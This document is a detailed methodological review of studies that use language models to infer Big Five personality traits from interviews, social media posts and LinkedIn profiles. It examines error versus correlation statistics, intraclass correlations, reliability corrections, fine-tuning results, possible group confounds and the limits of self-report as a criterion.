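The preprint reports lower categorical figures than the journal version for the three models that appear in both. Its exact match ran from 14% to 42%, and its highest kappa was .058. Neither version explains the change, but half-point scores may be responsible. A BFI-10 trait score can be 2.5 or 3.5, and the rule for questionnaire scores has no category for either. If the preprint left people with those scores uncategorized, no model answer could count as correct for them. This would explain why Llama's off-by-one accuracy with the step-by-step prompt was only 77% to 89% on four traits in the preprint but 100% on three in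 the journal version. A model that always answers "moderate" can fall short of 100% only if some people have no category.

### Where the statistics disagree

Llama's results with the step-by-step prompt show how badly these statistics can conflict. The prompt moved Llama's scores towards the middle of the scale, which is how Llama reached an off-by-one accuracy of 100% on three traits. It also had the lowest MAE and RMSE of all eight combinations of model and prompt on every trait except openness. Yet all five of its correlations were slightly negative, between −.05 and −.01. Someone choosing a model by average error or off-by-one accuracy would have picked one that showed no ability to tell people apart.

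One of those low errors can't be right as published. Llama's RMSE for conscientiousness was 1.236 with a correlation of −.017, while the self-report scores had a standard deviation of 1.30. With a correlation that close to zero, the RMSE can't be noticeably below the standard deviation if both were calculated for the same people. Perhaps the researchers excluded some failed answers when they calculated the error.

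DeepSeek similarly had the lowest errors of the four models on the single statements "is generally trusting", "tends to find fault with others", "does a thorough job" and "gets nervous easily", but its correlations on them were only −.06 to .05. For "tends to find fault with others", its MAE was 1.21, compared with 1.85 to 2.00 for the other three models, whose correlations were higher, at .14 to .17. The article gives DeepSeek an off-by-one accuracy of 88% on this statement in one sentence and 39% in the next, so at least one figure must be wrong.

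The amount of text also affected correlation and error differently. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini either the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 or the whole transcript, which averaged 2,955 words. The interviews opened with the previous day's activities, so the shortest version contained little else. Most of its correlations were below .06, while the 1,000-word version reached about .21 for conscientiousness and .22 for agreeableness. But the shortest version had the lowest RMSE for extraversion and openness, and the whole transcript had the highest RMSE for the other three traits.

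Correlation and kappa were much more consistent with each other. The highest kappa, .11, came from GPT-4.1 mini's step-by-step scores for conscientiousness, which correlated at .24 with self-report. A correlation of that size should produce a kappa of about .10 if the scores are normally distributed and each category contains a third of the people.

### Checking the errors against the spread of the scores

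Comparing these errors with those of the constant guess requires the standard deviations of the self-report scores. Neither version of the study gives them, but the same group's *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (October 2026) does, for the same number of people from the same collection. The table's R-squared values for GPT-4.1 mini's zero-shot scores are based on those standard deviations.

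| Trait | r | MAE | RMSE | RMSE of the constant guess | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .02 | .54 | .74 | .63 | −.36 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.30 | −.55 |
| Extraversion | .04 | .94 | 1.15 | 1.09 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.13 | −1.30 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.23 | −.36 |

The smallest RMSE in the study, for openness, is still larger than the error from giving everyone the average score. The same is true of 39 of the 40 combinations, and the exception is Llama's impossible figure for conscientiousness. R-squared is best for extraversion, where the correlation was close to zero, and much lower for conscientiousness, where the correlation was highest.

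Much of the excess error came from scores that were too favourable. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the models put up to 300 more people in the high category than the questionnaire did. If GPT-4.1 mini's scores had a standard deviation of no more than one point, the published errors imply that its average was 0.8 to 1.0 points too high for conscientiousness and 1.0 to 1.3 points too high for agreeableness.

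In one example from the supplement, a college student described a week of joining a sorority, with dancing, dinners and many friends. GPT-5 mini scored the student 4.5 for extraversion and 4.0 for agreeableness, but the student's self-report score was 2.0 for both. Zhu and colleagues think that models overrate people's sociability when they describe a sociable week. That is a reasonable explanation of one case, but it doesn't explain why correlations for extraversion, often among the easier traits to score elsewhere, were around or below zero in the whole sample.

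### Fixed cut-offs for error and correlation

*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, September 2025) used fixed cut-offs to grade models on the same interviews. An MAE of .5 or less counted as high precision, .5 to .8 as common and sometimes acceptable, and anything over 1.0 as poor. Correlations above .5 counted as strong, .3 to .5 as moderate and below .3 as weak. The October 2026 article keeps these cut-offs.

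The cut-offs for MAE are too easy for openness and too harsh for conscientiousness. The constant guess is equally uninformative for both traits, but with normally distributed scores its MAE would be about .50 for openness, on the border of the best grade, "high precision", and about 1.04 for conscientiousness, which counts as poor, the worst grade. A model with an MAE of .85 for conscientiousness would fall outside the acceptable range even though its error was nearly a fifth lower than that of the constant guess.

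After fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3.1 8B reached an MAE of .431 for openness, which qualifies as high precision, but its correlation was −.064. The model probably gave everyone a score close to the average, which would keep the error low without capturing differences between people. Zhu and colleagues called the contrast between the two statistics a challenge for the field, but they still wrote that Llama captured openness better.

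Fixed cut-offs for r have a similar weakness. The BFI-10's retest correlation of .56 would barely count as strong, and a mediocre model can pass the cut-off if the people in the sample are unusually varied.

### Training models on the interviews

The October 2026 article compares prompting with several kinds of training. The researchers used 414 interviews for training and kept the remaining fifth, about 104 people, for testing. They tried three approaches:

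- They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on transcripts paired with self-report scores, and repeated the training once with the same settings.
- They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, on Llama 2 7B and RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The rank sets how many weights the method adds.
- They turned each transcript into an embedding and trained a regression to predict the five scores from it, using four different embedding models.

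The table gives the correlations for the LoRA models at the lowest rank and for the best of the embedding models.

| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | −.03 | .16 | −.09 | .07 | −.03 |
| GPT-5 mini, step by step | −.01 | .16 | −.09 | .10 | −.03 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | .04 | −.06 | .14 | .30 | .06 |
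| RoBERTa, LoRA | .26 | .35 | .15 | .18 | .25 |
| Regression on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | .06 | .57 | .25 | .53 | .25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, run 1 | −.09 | .69 | .39 | .63 | .42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, run 2 | −.14 | .72 | .17 | .63 | .40 |

Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached a correlation of .718 for conscientiousness, nearly three times its best zero-shot result in the earlier study. Its correlations for openness were negative in both runs. The researchers conclude that models contain signs of personality but need training to turn them into questionnaire scores. They suggest that conscientiousness and agreeableness show more clearly in language than openness does.

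With 104 people, the 95% confidence interval for .718 runs from about .61 to .80, so sampling error alone can't explain the gap between it and the usual .3. Smaller differences in the table are less certain. The extraversion correlation fell from .39 to .17 when the researchers repeated the same training. Changing the LoRA rank from 8 to 16 lowered RoBERTa's correlation for conscientiousness from .35 to .14. The researchers tested the trained models on a single split of the data and acknowledge that another split could give different results.

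The results also changed a great deal between versions of the paper. The October 2026 article began as a September 2025 preprint. When Zhu and colleagues submitted it to the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2025, its abstract reported that every correlation was below .26. That version did not include the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, but it did include a regression on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which had a correlation of .07 for conscientiousness and .12 for agreeableness. In the published article, the same embedding model and type of regression reached .48 and .45. A different random split would rarely produce so large a jump with about 104 test participants, and the article doesn't explain it.

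### Did the models recognize the groups?

A trained model could have predicted many of these scores by identifying each person's group. The 555 people came from five earlier studies: 103 were firefighters, 61 had multiple sclerosis, 254 had been through an injury or another traumatic event, 84 were first-year college students and 53 were adults from the community. Each study asked some questions of its own, such as what firefighting was like and how the firefighters coped with it. Almost any language model could tell the firefighters' transcripts from the students'. If the groups' average scores differed, a model could learn to give each person their group's average without learning to tell a conscientious firefighter from a careless one.

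None of the Kent State papers tests this explanation, but the October 2026 article warns that the findings may not hold equally well in any single population, because the sample combines several populations.

If a model predicts each person's score from group averages alone, r is the square root of the share of the variance that lies between groups. An r of .718 for conscientiousness would require the groups to account for 52% of the variance, and an r of .631 for agreeableness would require 40%. With a standard deviation of 1.30, 52% would mean something like half the sample belonging to groups that average 3.7 and half to groups that average 1.8. These shares are large, so differences between groups may explain only part of the correlation.

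The self-report scores seem to come from a mixture of very different groups. For comparison, *Depression, anxiety, and associated factors in patients with diabetes* cites averages for 132,515 American adults on the 44-item BFI.

 The table sets them beside the Kent State sample.

| Trait | Kent State average (SD) | American adults, range of averages (SD) | r, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
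| Conscientiousness | 2.74 (1.30) | 3.45 to 3.93 (.73) | .69, .72 |
| Agreeableness | 2.63 (1.13) | 3.64 to 4.01 (.67 to .72) | .63, .63 |
| Neuroticism | 2.93 (1.23) | 2.92 to 3.32 (.82 to .99) | .42, .40 |
| Extraversion | 3.03 (1.09) | 3.10 to 3.31 (.85 to .90) | .39, .17 |
| Openness | 3.35 (.63) | 3.79 to 3.96 (.66 to .73) | −.09, −.14 |

The Kent State averages for conscientiousness and agreeableness are lower by .7 to 1.4 points, and the scores are spread much more widely. The openness scores vary less, although two-item scores normally vary more than scores from a longer form. The more excess spread a trait has, the better the fine-tuned model predicted it. Large differences between groups would produce this pattern.

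A model that does measure personality would also get a high correlation here, because a wider spread of scores raises any correlation. By the formula for range restriction, the average correlation of .37 that a trained model reached on Facebook posts would rise to .58 in a sample whose scores varied 1.78 times as much, as conscientiousness scores do here. Even for such a model, the high correlation would partly reflect who was in the sample.

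The amount of training data points more clearly towards group recognition. Trained on as few as 82 people, the regression on text-embedding-3-small reached a correlation of .58 for conscientiousness, compared with .48 when trained on all 414. It should be hard to learn subtle signs of conscientiousness from 82 long interviews, but easy to learn five averages. The researchers suggest that the decline with more data may reflect a regression setting they did not tune.

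The pilot may show how models perform within one group, because its participants were probably the firefighters. Of its 102 participants, 94% were men of working age, and the pooled collection included 103 firefighters. Correlations for conscientiousness were slightly below zero in the pilot, whereas the four models' zero-shot correlations in the pooled sample were .15 to .25. The models' average conscientiousness scores were within .4 points of self-report in the pilot, but GPT-4.1 mini's average was nearly a point above self-report in the pooled sample. If the models rated both samples about equally, the firefighters must have rated themselves as much more conscientious than the other participants rated themselves. The models and prompts differed between the two samples, so this comparison is only suggestive.

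Pooling can hide a real correlation as well as create a false one. On the statement "is outgoing, sociable", GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had correlations of .24 and .17 in the pilot, but the correlations for all four models were slightly below zero in the pooled sample. Suppose students talk about parties more than patients do but rate themselves no more outgoing. A model that scores the students higher would then have a lower correlation in the pooled sample than within either group. Some of the weak zero-shot results may therefore understate the models' ability.

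The LoRA results are some evidence against the group explanation. Llama 2 7B should have been able to distinguish a firefighter from a student, yet its correlation for conscientiousness after training was −.06. However, it may have learned poorly from the 414 examples.

A mismatch in how the five studies recorded answers could also have created large differences between groups. GESIS's *BFI-10 English Items* numbers the answers from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree". The version in *Effect of the Big Five Personality on the intention to use mHealth* numbers them in the opposite order. If one study had used the first version and nobody had reversed its scores before pooling, its participants would seem unusually careless and disagreeable. Nothing in the Kent State papers indicates that this happened, and such an error should also have widened the spread of openness.

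Still, some of the errors are strange enough to justify checking. On "tends to be lazy", GPT-5 mini's ratings differed from people's own by 2.55 points on average. Answering 3 for everyone would never be off by more than 2 points, so the model and the participants must often have been at opposite ends of the scale. The sorority student's scores of 2.0 for extraversion and agreeableness would both become 4.0 if reversed, close to the model's 4.5 and 4.0, but the researchers chose this single case to illustrate a large error.

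Correlations within each group would largely answer this question. Another test would be to train a model on four groups and evaluate it on the fifth. The supplement to the December 2025 article has no results by group. The October 2026 article describes several appendix tables but mentions no correlations within groups, and its main text doesn't give the groups' average trait scores. It is therefore unknown how much of the .718 would remain among firefighters alone or students alone.

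## Consistency across repeated runs and across models

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can score the same transcript differently on different runs. Inconsistent scoring could have explained why the models' scores in the Kent State study barely correlated with self-report. Zhu and colleagues checked this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how closely repeated runs, or different raters, agree on each person's score. It is similar to kappa, but uses numerical scores instead of categories.

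### How the ICC works

Imagine a table of scores with a row for each person and a column for each run. The scores vary because people differ, because one run may score everybody higher than another does, and because runs disagree about particular people. Call these three variances P, R and E. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people, and it has two main versions:

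consistency = P / (P + E)

agreement = P / (P + R + E)

A shift that affects everyone equally counts as error in agreement, but not in consistency or Pearson's r. Both formulas apply to the score from a single run. For the average of k runs, R and E are each divided by k, because random errors partly cancel out.

Suppose four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one run and 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the next. The variance is 1.67 between people (P), .5 between runs (R) and 0 for residual error (E). The consistency ICC is 1.00, while the agreement ICC is .77 for a single run and .87 for the average of the two. All three values are correct for the same eight scores, so readers need to know which form of ICC was used to interpret the result.

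Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the coefficient and ask researchers to state which one they used, along with the software and a 95% confidence interval. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn that the choice can change the verdict on one data set from poor to almost perfect, and worry that some researchers may be tempted to pick the most flattering coefficient.

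The right form of the intraclass correlation depends on how people will use the scores. An employer who plans to run the model once per applicant needs the single-run form, and one who compares the result with a fixed cutoff needs the form that measures agreement. Koo and Li recommend the agreement form whenever one rater repeats its own measurements. They call values below .5 poor, .5 to .75 moderate, .75 to .9 good and anything higher excellent, and apply these labels to the whole confidence interval. The labels are the same for single runs and averages, so a researcher can earn a higher label by averaging more runs.

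An ICC can also be low because the people in the sample are alike. Scorer B gives everyone a 3, so P is zero and the ICC is undefined. If its scores varied randomly by a hundredth of a point, the ICC would be about zero, even though no score changed noticeably.

A high ICC can be just as misleading. A hypothetical Scorer C judges extraversion only by how many social events people mention from the past week. It gives scores of 2, 5, 3, 1 and 4 to five people whose self-report scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. It gives the same scores on every rerun, so every form of the ICC is 1.00, but the scores' correlation with self-report is zero.

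### Three runs on 50 interviews

Zhu and colleagues picked 50 of their participants at random and had GPT-4.1 mini score each interview three times, shuffling the order of its segments between runs. The preprint by Zhu and colleagues gives the same results but names the model as GPT-4o mini. It also states the form, which the main text of the journal version leaves out: consistency for the average of three runs. An average-based ICC converts to a single-run one by the formula

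single = average / (k − (k − 1) × average)

The table adds these calculated values and, for comparison, GPT-4.1 mini's zero-shot correlations with self-report in the full sample.

| Trait | ICC, average of three runs | ICC, single run (calculated) | r with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 | over .98 | .25 |
| Extraversion | .97 | .92 | .04 |
| Neuroticism | .95 | .86 | .07 |
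| Openness | .88 | .71 | .02 |
| Agreeableness | .81 | .59 | .13 |

The ICC of .81 for agreeableness is "good" on Koo and Li's scale, but the reliability of a score from one run is only "moderate". For individual BFI-10 statements, the published ICCs ranged from .61 to .93, which is equivalent to about .34 to .82 for one run.

Erratic scoring can't explain the weak correlations, though. Random error limits a measure's correlation with any other measure to the square root of its reliability. For a single agreeableness score, that limit is √.59 = .77, so removing all the random error would raise the observed correlation of .13 only to about .17.

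The most repeatable ratings weren't the most accurate. "Is outgoing, sociable" tied for the highest ICC of the ten statements, at .93, but its correlation with people's own answers was slightly negative. "Tends to be lazy" had the second-lowest ICC, .75, and the highest correlation in the study, .27.

Repeatability also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Zhu and colleagues set GPT-4.1 mini's temperature to a low .2. Lowering the temperature makes reruns more alike, but it doesn't give the model more information about the person.

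### LinkedIn profiles and Microsoft Copilot

Agreement between repeated runs can depend on the trait. In *In the Blink of an AI*, Härtel had Microsoft Copilot, then powered by GPT-4, judge the Big Five, narcissism and intelligence from 406 LinkedIn profiles, twice for each profile. The two sets of scores correlated at up to .81 for easily observed traits, but as low as .31 for less visible ones.

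Copilot's reliability was .31, so a user would have to average about nine runs to reach .80. Härtel also found that Copilot used a restricted range of scores and tended to be too positive, which may explain some of the inconsistency. If nearly every profile gets a favourable score, small random changes are enough to reorder people.

Copilot's scores correlated at .24 with people's results on an intelligence test, and at .20 with their test scores for openness and for extraversion. Härtel found no convergent validity for the less visible traits. Here too, inconsistency only partly explains the low correlations, because a reliability of .81 would allow a correlation of up to .90, and even a reliability of .31 would allow up to .56.

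Härtel coded 32 features of the profiles and concluded that Copilot used some valid clues, with some consistency, but relied on them too broadly. Härtel considers claims that language models can validly infer personality from LinkedIn potentially harmful, because employers who believe them may reject suitable applicants and face legal action.

### Why a rerun is not a retest

The Kent State preprint called its repeated runs "test–retest reliability", which the journal version changed to "inference stability". The new name is better because a retest in psychology means measuring the same person again on another occasion. Rerunning a model on one transcript is closer to what Koo and Li call intrarater reliability, as when a doctor reads the same X-ray twice.

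A second interview after a quieter week would therefore reveal Scorer C's mistake, but a rerun would not. The same is true of GPT-5 mini's high extraversion score for the college student who had just joined a sorority.

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), Marengo, Montag and Settanni ran both kinds of test. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 1,214 Italian Facebook users ten times from one year of posts, and then scored them from the previous year's posts. The table gives GPT-4o's results. The first two columns are agreement ICCs for the more recent year, and the others are rank correlations between ten-run averages, adjusted for sex and age.

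| Trait | Same posts, single run | Same posts, average of ten | Posts from the year before | Gemini 1.5 Pro, same posts | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .84 | .98 | .57 | .77 | .18 |
| Agreeableness | .89 | .99 | .45 | .69 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .70 | .96 | .37 | .54 | .14 |
| Neuroticism | .77 | .97 | .48 | .53 | .11 |
| Openness | .85 | .98 | .58 | .78 | .18 |

Averaging ten runs removed nearly all the randomness, but the scores still changed a great deal when the posts changed. Gemini's scores were more consistent across reruns, with single-run ICCs of .90 to .98, but no more consistent across years, at .38 to .53. A researcher who compared the models only on reruns would have preferred Gemini for an advantage that did not extend to new posts.

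Correlations of .37 to .58 over a year are fairly good for a personality measure based on a few dozen posts, considering that the BFI-10's correlation was .56 over six to ten weeks. Marengo and colleagues take this stability as evidence that lasting traits show in everyday language. It may also reflect lasting habits that have little to do with the trait. Someone who posts about football every week will get similar scores from one year to the next, even if the model is wrong about what those posts indicate.

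### When models agree with each other

Zhu and colleagues also treated GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model as three raters of the same people and measured their agreement with the single-rater agreement ICC. With the plain prompt, the ICC ranged from .54 to .76 across traits. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, it fell to between .11 and .34. On single BFI-10 statements, it ranged from about zero to .26.

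The researchers suggest that written reasoning amplifies each model's own way of interpreting a transcript. That may be right, but the agreement ICC also falls when one model's scores shift as a whole, and the step-by-step prompt moved Llama's scores towards the middle of the scale while barely changing the others'. For example, if three models' scores each have a standard deviation of .6 and the consistency ICC across the models is .65, the agreement ICC drops to .34 when one model scores everyone a point lower, even though each model still ranks people in the same order. Publishing the consistency ICC as well would show how much of the fall came from such a shift.

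With the plain prompt, the three models agreed most on neuroticism, at .76, but GPT-4.1 mini's neuroticism scores correlated with self-report at only .07 and Llama's at −.10. The models were picking up something in the interviews other than what people reported about themselves on the questionnaire.

The Facebook scores have the same pattern. GPT-4o's and Gemini's extraversion scores correlated at .77 with each other and at .18 each with self-report. If the two sets of scores had only self-reported extraversion in common, they would correlate at .18 × .18 = .03, or .04 after correcting for the unreliability of the ten-item questionnaire. Nearly all the agreement therefore comes from something other than the extraversion that the questionnaire measures.

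Marengo and colleagues think both models capture similar signals relevant to personality. The models might, for example, detect how sociable people really are, even where people misjudge themselves. But two models trained on similar text could also share a stereotype, such as that people who post party photos are extraverts, and they would agree just as closely if it were false. NeoAcademic's *Computing Intraclass Correlations (ICC) as Estimates of Interrater Reliability in SPSS* (2011) makes the same point about human raters, whose reliability shows only that they are measuring something consistently, possibly a mixture of several things.

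Real signals in the text and shared stereotypes both produce agreement between models, so further agreement cannot show which is responsible. Telling them apart requires information from outside the models and the text, such as ratings by friends or records of what people later did. Self-report is one such criterion, and by that measure most of what the models agreed about was not the trait as people see it in themselves.

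Both models clearly shared some errors, such as scoring agreeableness and conscientiousness too low. They received the same prompt, which labeled the scale differently from the questionnaire, so the wording may have caused part of these errors. Adding a third model with the same prompt wouldn't remove such an error.

### When averaging helps

Averaging scores across models cancels only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose someone's true extraversion is 2, but three models all add 1.5 points because the person described an unusually social week. Each model also makes its own error, +.4, −.3 and −.1, so they give scores of 3.9, 3.2 and 3.4. The average is 3.5, which still includes the full shared error. The close agreement between the three scores might make the average look trustworthy.

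Averaging ratings across models can raise their correlation with self-report only up to a limit. If each model's ratings correlate r with self-report and m with every other model's ratings, the correlation between their average and self-report approaches r/√m as more models are added. With both years of posts combined, GPT-4o's and Gemini's extraversion ratings correlated at .22 and .21 with self-report and at .83 with each other. Averaging any number of similar models would therefore raise the correlation to at most about .24.

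Averaging the two models' scores gave a correlation of .23 for extraversion. Across the five traits, averaging raised correlations by at most .01 over the better model alone, and for neuroticism it lowered the correlation by .01. Giving GPT-4o a second year of posts helped slightly more, raising correlations by .01 to .03 over the better single year. This makes sense because scores varied more between years than between models, so a second year had more error to cancel.

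Averaging two models' scores can correct the level of the scores if one model is too high and the other too low. When both are wrong in the same direction, the average lies between them and may be worse than the better model. This probably happened with extraversion, which both models overestimated, Gemini by more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone had the lowest error on that trait, while the combination had the lowest error on the other four.

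Averaging did help with Wright and colleagues' seven models, so their errors must have been at least partly independent. But averaging models that disagree is useful only if each model's ratings contain some information about the trait. With the step-by-step prompt, the Kent State models disagreed a great deal, so averaging could in principle cancel much of their error. Yet if three models each correlate .05 with self-report and .20 with one another, their average correlates only .07 with self-report.

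## Self-report as the standard of comparison

Averaging scores from repeated runs or from several models can cancel random errors, but it doesn't show whether the model or the questionnaire is right when they disagree. If someone describes themselves as calm and a model scores them as anxious, the person may be mistaken.

### How well people know themselves

In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire argues that people have so much at stake in judging their own personality that strong motives distort their view of it. These distortions go in many directions, which makes them a problem for correlation. If some people flatter themselves and others run themselves down, the questionnaire ranks people in the wrong order, and even a perfect judge of personality would disagree with it.

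Vazire describes an extreme case in an article for the Association for Psychological Science. People's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality, because some overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. The people close to them often rated them even more positively, but gave the highest ratings to the smartest and most attractive people. Like Scorer A, they ranked people in roughly the right order even though the level of their ratings was wrong.

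The Kent State researchers accept this objection in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. They note that self-reports partly reflect people's image of themselves, and they describe their models' scores as predictions of self-report rather than measurements of personality.

There are strong reasons to trust self-report, though. Questionnaire scores help to predict life outcomes, which they could hardly do if they were mostly self-deception. People also know things about themselves that nobody else can observe. Someone who lies awake worrying may seem perfectly relaxed at work. According to *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, part of a W. W. Norton textbook by the psychologist David Funder, people have better insight into their own emotional experience than anyone else does. A language model usually has even less evidence than a colleague, since it reads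 a few minutes of talk, while the person can draw on a lifetime of memories. If the model and the person disagree about how anxious the person is, the model is more likely to be wrong.

### Correcting for random error

Some questionnaire error is random. People misread a statement, or hesitate between a 3 and a 4 and pick one. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without such errors.

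Suppose a person's self-report score x is an error-free score t plus a random error, where t is the average score they would get over endless repetitions. The model's score y is likewise an error-free score u plus a random error. The covariance of x and y is the average product of people's deviations from the mean of each score. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to t and u, this covariance equals that of t and u.

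The errors do widen the spread of the scores. Reliability, in this model, is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. If the questionnaire's reliability is a and the model's is b, the standard deviation of t is √a times that of x, and the standard deviation of u is √b times that of y. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

r between t and u = (r between x and y) / √(ab)

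If a model measured t perfectly, its scores would still correlate only √a with the questionnaire. This is the reliability ceiling.

Researchers often estimate a with Cronbach's alpha, which they can calculate from a single sitting. For a scale with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the summed score)

If the answers to different items are unrelated, the two variances in the fraction are equal and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to every item after reverse scoring, alpha is 1. For two items with equal variances and a correlation of c, the formula reduces to 2c/(1 + c).

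In the Kent State sample, alpha for the BFI-10 ranged from .429 for openness to .693 for conscientiousness. If the two items in each scale had equal variances, the openness items correlated at only about .27 and the conscientiousness items at about .53. Reliability therefore limits correlations with the questionnaire scores to √.429 = .65 for openness and √.693 = .83 for conscientiousness. The table corrects for unreliability in the questionnaire only.

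| Model | Trait | r with self-report | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | Openness | .02 | .03 |
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Openness | −.03 | −.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | Conscientiousness | .25 | .30 |
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Conscientiousness | .16 | .19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, run 2 | Conscientiousness | .72 | .86 |

The correction leaves a correlation near zero still small, because dividing by .65 increases it by only about half. A negative correlation becomes more negative. GPT-4.1 mini's correlation for openness has a 95% confidence interval of about −.07 to .11, and correcting both ends gives −.10 to .16. For a true correlation of .40 to appear as .02, the questionnaire's reliability would have to be .0025, meaning its scores would be almost pure noise. The questionnaire's poor measurement of openness therefore does not explain why the models failed.

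### The dispute over alpha

Alpha is a contested estimate of reliability for a two-item scale. It equals reliability if both items measure the same thing equally well and their errors are unrelated. If the items measure different parts of a trait, alpha underestimates reliability. This is a concern for the BFI-10, because its designers chose each pair of items for breadth. For example, someone who is lazy about housework but thorough at work may give the same two answers every time, yet alpha counts the mismatch between those answers as error.

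Pairing a normal item with a reversed one can lower alpha further. A habit of agreeing with everything pushes the two scores in opposite directions, which weakens the correlation between the items even though the errors cancel in the total.

Correcting a correlation with a reliability estimate that is too low makes the result too high. At an alpha of .429, an observed correlation of .70 would become 1.07, above the maximum of 1. Some researchers therefore prefer the retest correlation, but it counts real change as error, and people who remember their first answers can inflate it. Neither figure shows whether two items cover enough of the trait.

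The choice of reliability estimate makes little difference when the correlation is weak. GPT-4.1 mini's correlation of .25 for conscientiousness rises to .30 when corrected with alpha, .33 with the BFI-10's retest correlation of .56, and .29 with the .73 found among students. The same three reliabilities raise the fine-tuned model's .72 to .86, .96 and .84. These values are very high for a short interview about recent events, which adds to the suspicion that the model was partly detecting which group each person came from.

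Spearman's correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If someone is interviewed and fills in the form on the same bad day, their mood may affect both. The observed correlation is then already too high, and the correction raises it further.

### Scaling by people's own consistency

Another way to allow for inconsistent answers is to compare the model's accuracy with how well people reproduce their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in the 44-item BFI, answered attitude questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and played economic games. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. A language model then read each transcript and answered the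 questions as that person would. The researchers first used GPT-4o, then Claude Opus 5.5 in a version from November 2026.

Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by the person's two-week consistency and called the result normalized accuracy. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that the model predicts people's answers as well as people repeat them. The table gives several results for the Big Five, all from the same interviews.

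| Big Five result, using interviews | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within each person | .77 | .83 | .95 |
| The same, normalized | .80 | .95 | |
| Correlation across people, average of five traits | .48 | .56 | .86 |

The top row reports a different kind of correlation from most other studies. For each person, the researchers correlated the model's five trait scores with the person's own five, then averaged these correlations across people. This tests whether the model correctly identifies which of a person's traits are high and which are low. Many people have similar profiles, with agreeableness well above neuroticism, for example, so a program could do quite well by giving everyone the same typical profile. Claude Opus 5.5 reached .73 when given only a person's age, sex, race and politics.

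The bottom row shows the usual correlation, calculated across people for one trait at a time. GPT-4o's average of .48 comes from values of .35 for agreeableness, .39 for openness, .45 for extraversion, .52 for conscientiousness and .68 for neuroticism. Claude Opus 5.5's .56 rises to .61 after Spearman's correction for random error in both measures. This is well above the typical .3 for free text, though the model had two hours of conversation.

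Normalizing divides by the retest correlation, whereas Spearman's correction divides by its square root. Normalizing Claude Opus 5.5's correlation across people would give .56/.86 = .65. Normalized values can exceed 1, because an error-free measure of the trait would correlate √.86 = .93 with people's first answers. Their own second answers correlate only .86 with the first because they contain new random errors.

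The published normalized values are also higher than the ratios of the averages. Dividing .83 by .95 gives .87, but the table has .95. The researchers probably divided for each person before averaging, which produces very high ratios for people whose own answers were erratic. With survey answers as well as the interview, Claude Opus 5.5 had a normalized value of 1.00, although its correlation was .86 and people's own correlation was .95.

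Later reports of the study describe these figures imprecisely. *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives an "80% correlation" on the personality test, but this figure matches GPT-4o's normalized value, which is not a correlation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) correctly explains that the study's 85% for the GSS is normalized, but says only that the simulations predicted the Big Five "comparably". The figures to compare with other studies of personality scoring are the correlations across people, which are .48 for GPT-4o and .56 for Claude Opus 5.5.

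Neither normalizing nor Spearman's correction deals with the objection that people misjudge themselves, because someone can make the same mistake both times.

### Passing states

A trait is how someone usually is, while a state is how they feel or behave at a particular time. Texts often record states, as when the sorority student described a sociable week. In the Kent State interviews about stress, an easy-going person having a terrible month might sound highly neurotic.

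Suppose lasting differences between people account for 30% of the variance in how sociable they seem in an account of one day. By the reliability formula, even a perfect reader's ratings of those accounts would correlate only √.30 = .55 with the trait. If the reader averaged ratings over 15 days and the daily fluctuations were independent, the maximum correlation would rise to .93. Adding days helps because more and less sociable days cancel out, which doesn't happen with a longer account of one day.

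When the interview and questionnaire are close together, a shared mood could also raise their agreement. Park and colleagues checked for a similar effect by comparing Claude Opus 5.5's interview-based answers to the GSS with those people gave two weeks later. Its accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.5%, so temporary influences explain little of the agreement on attitudes. However, mood may affect neuroticism scores more than opinions about taxes or abortion.

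### When people describe themselves

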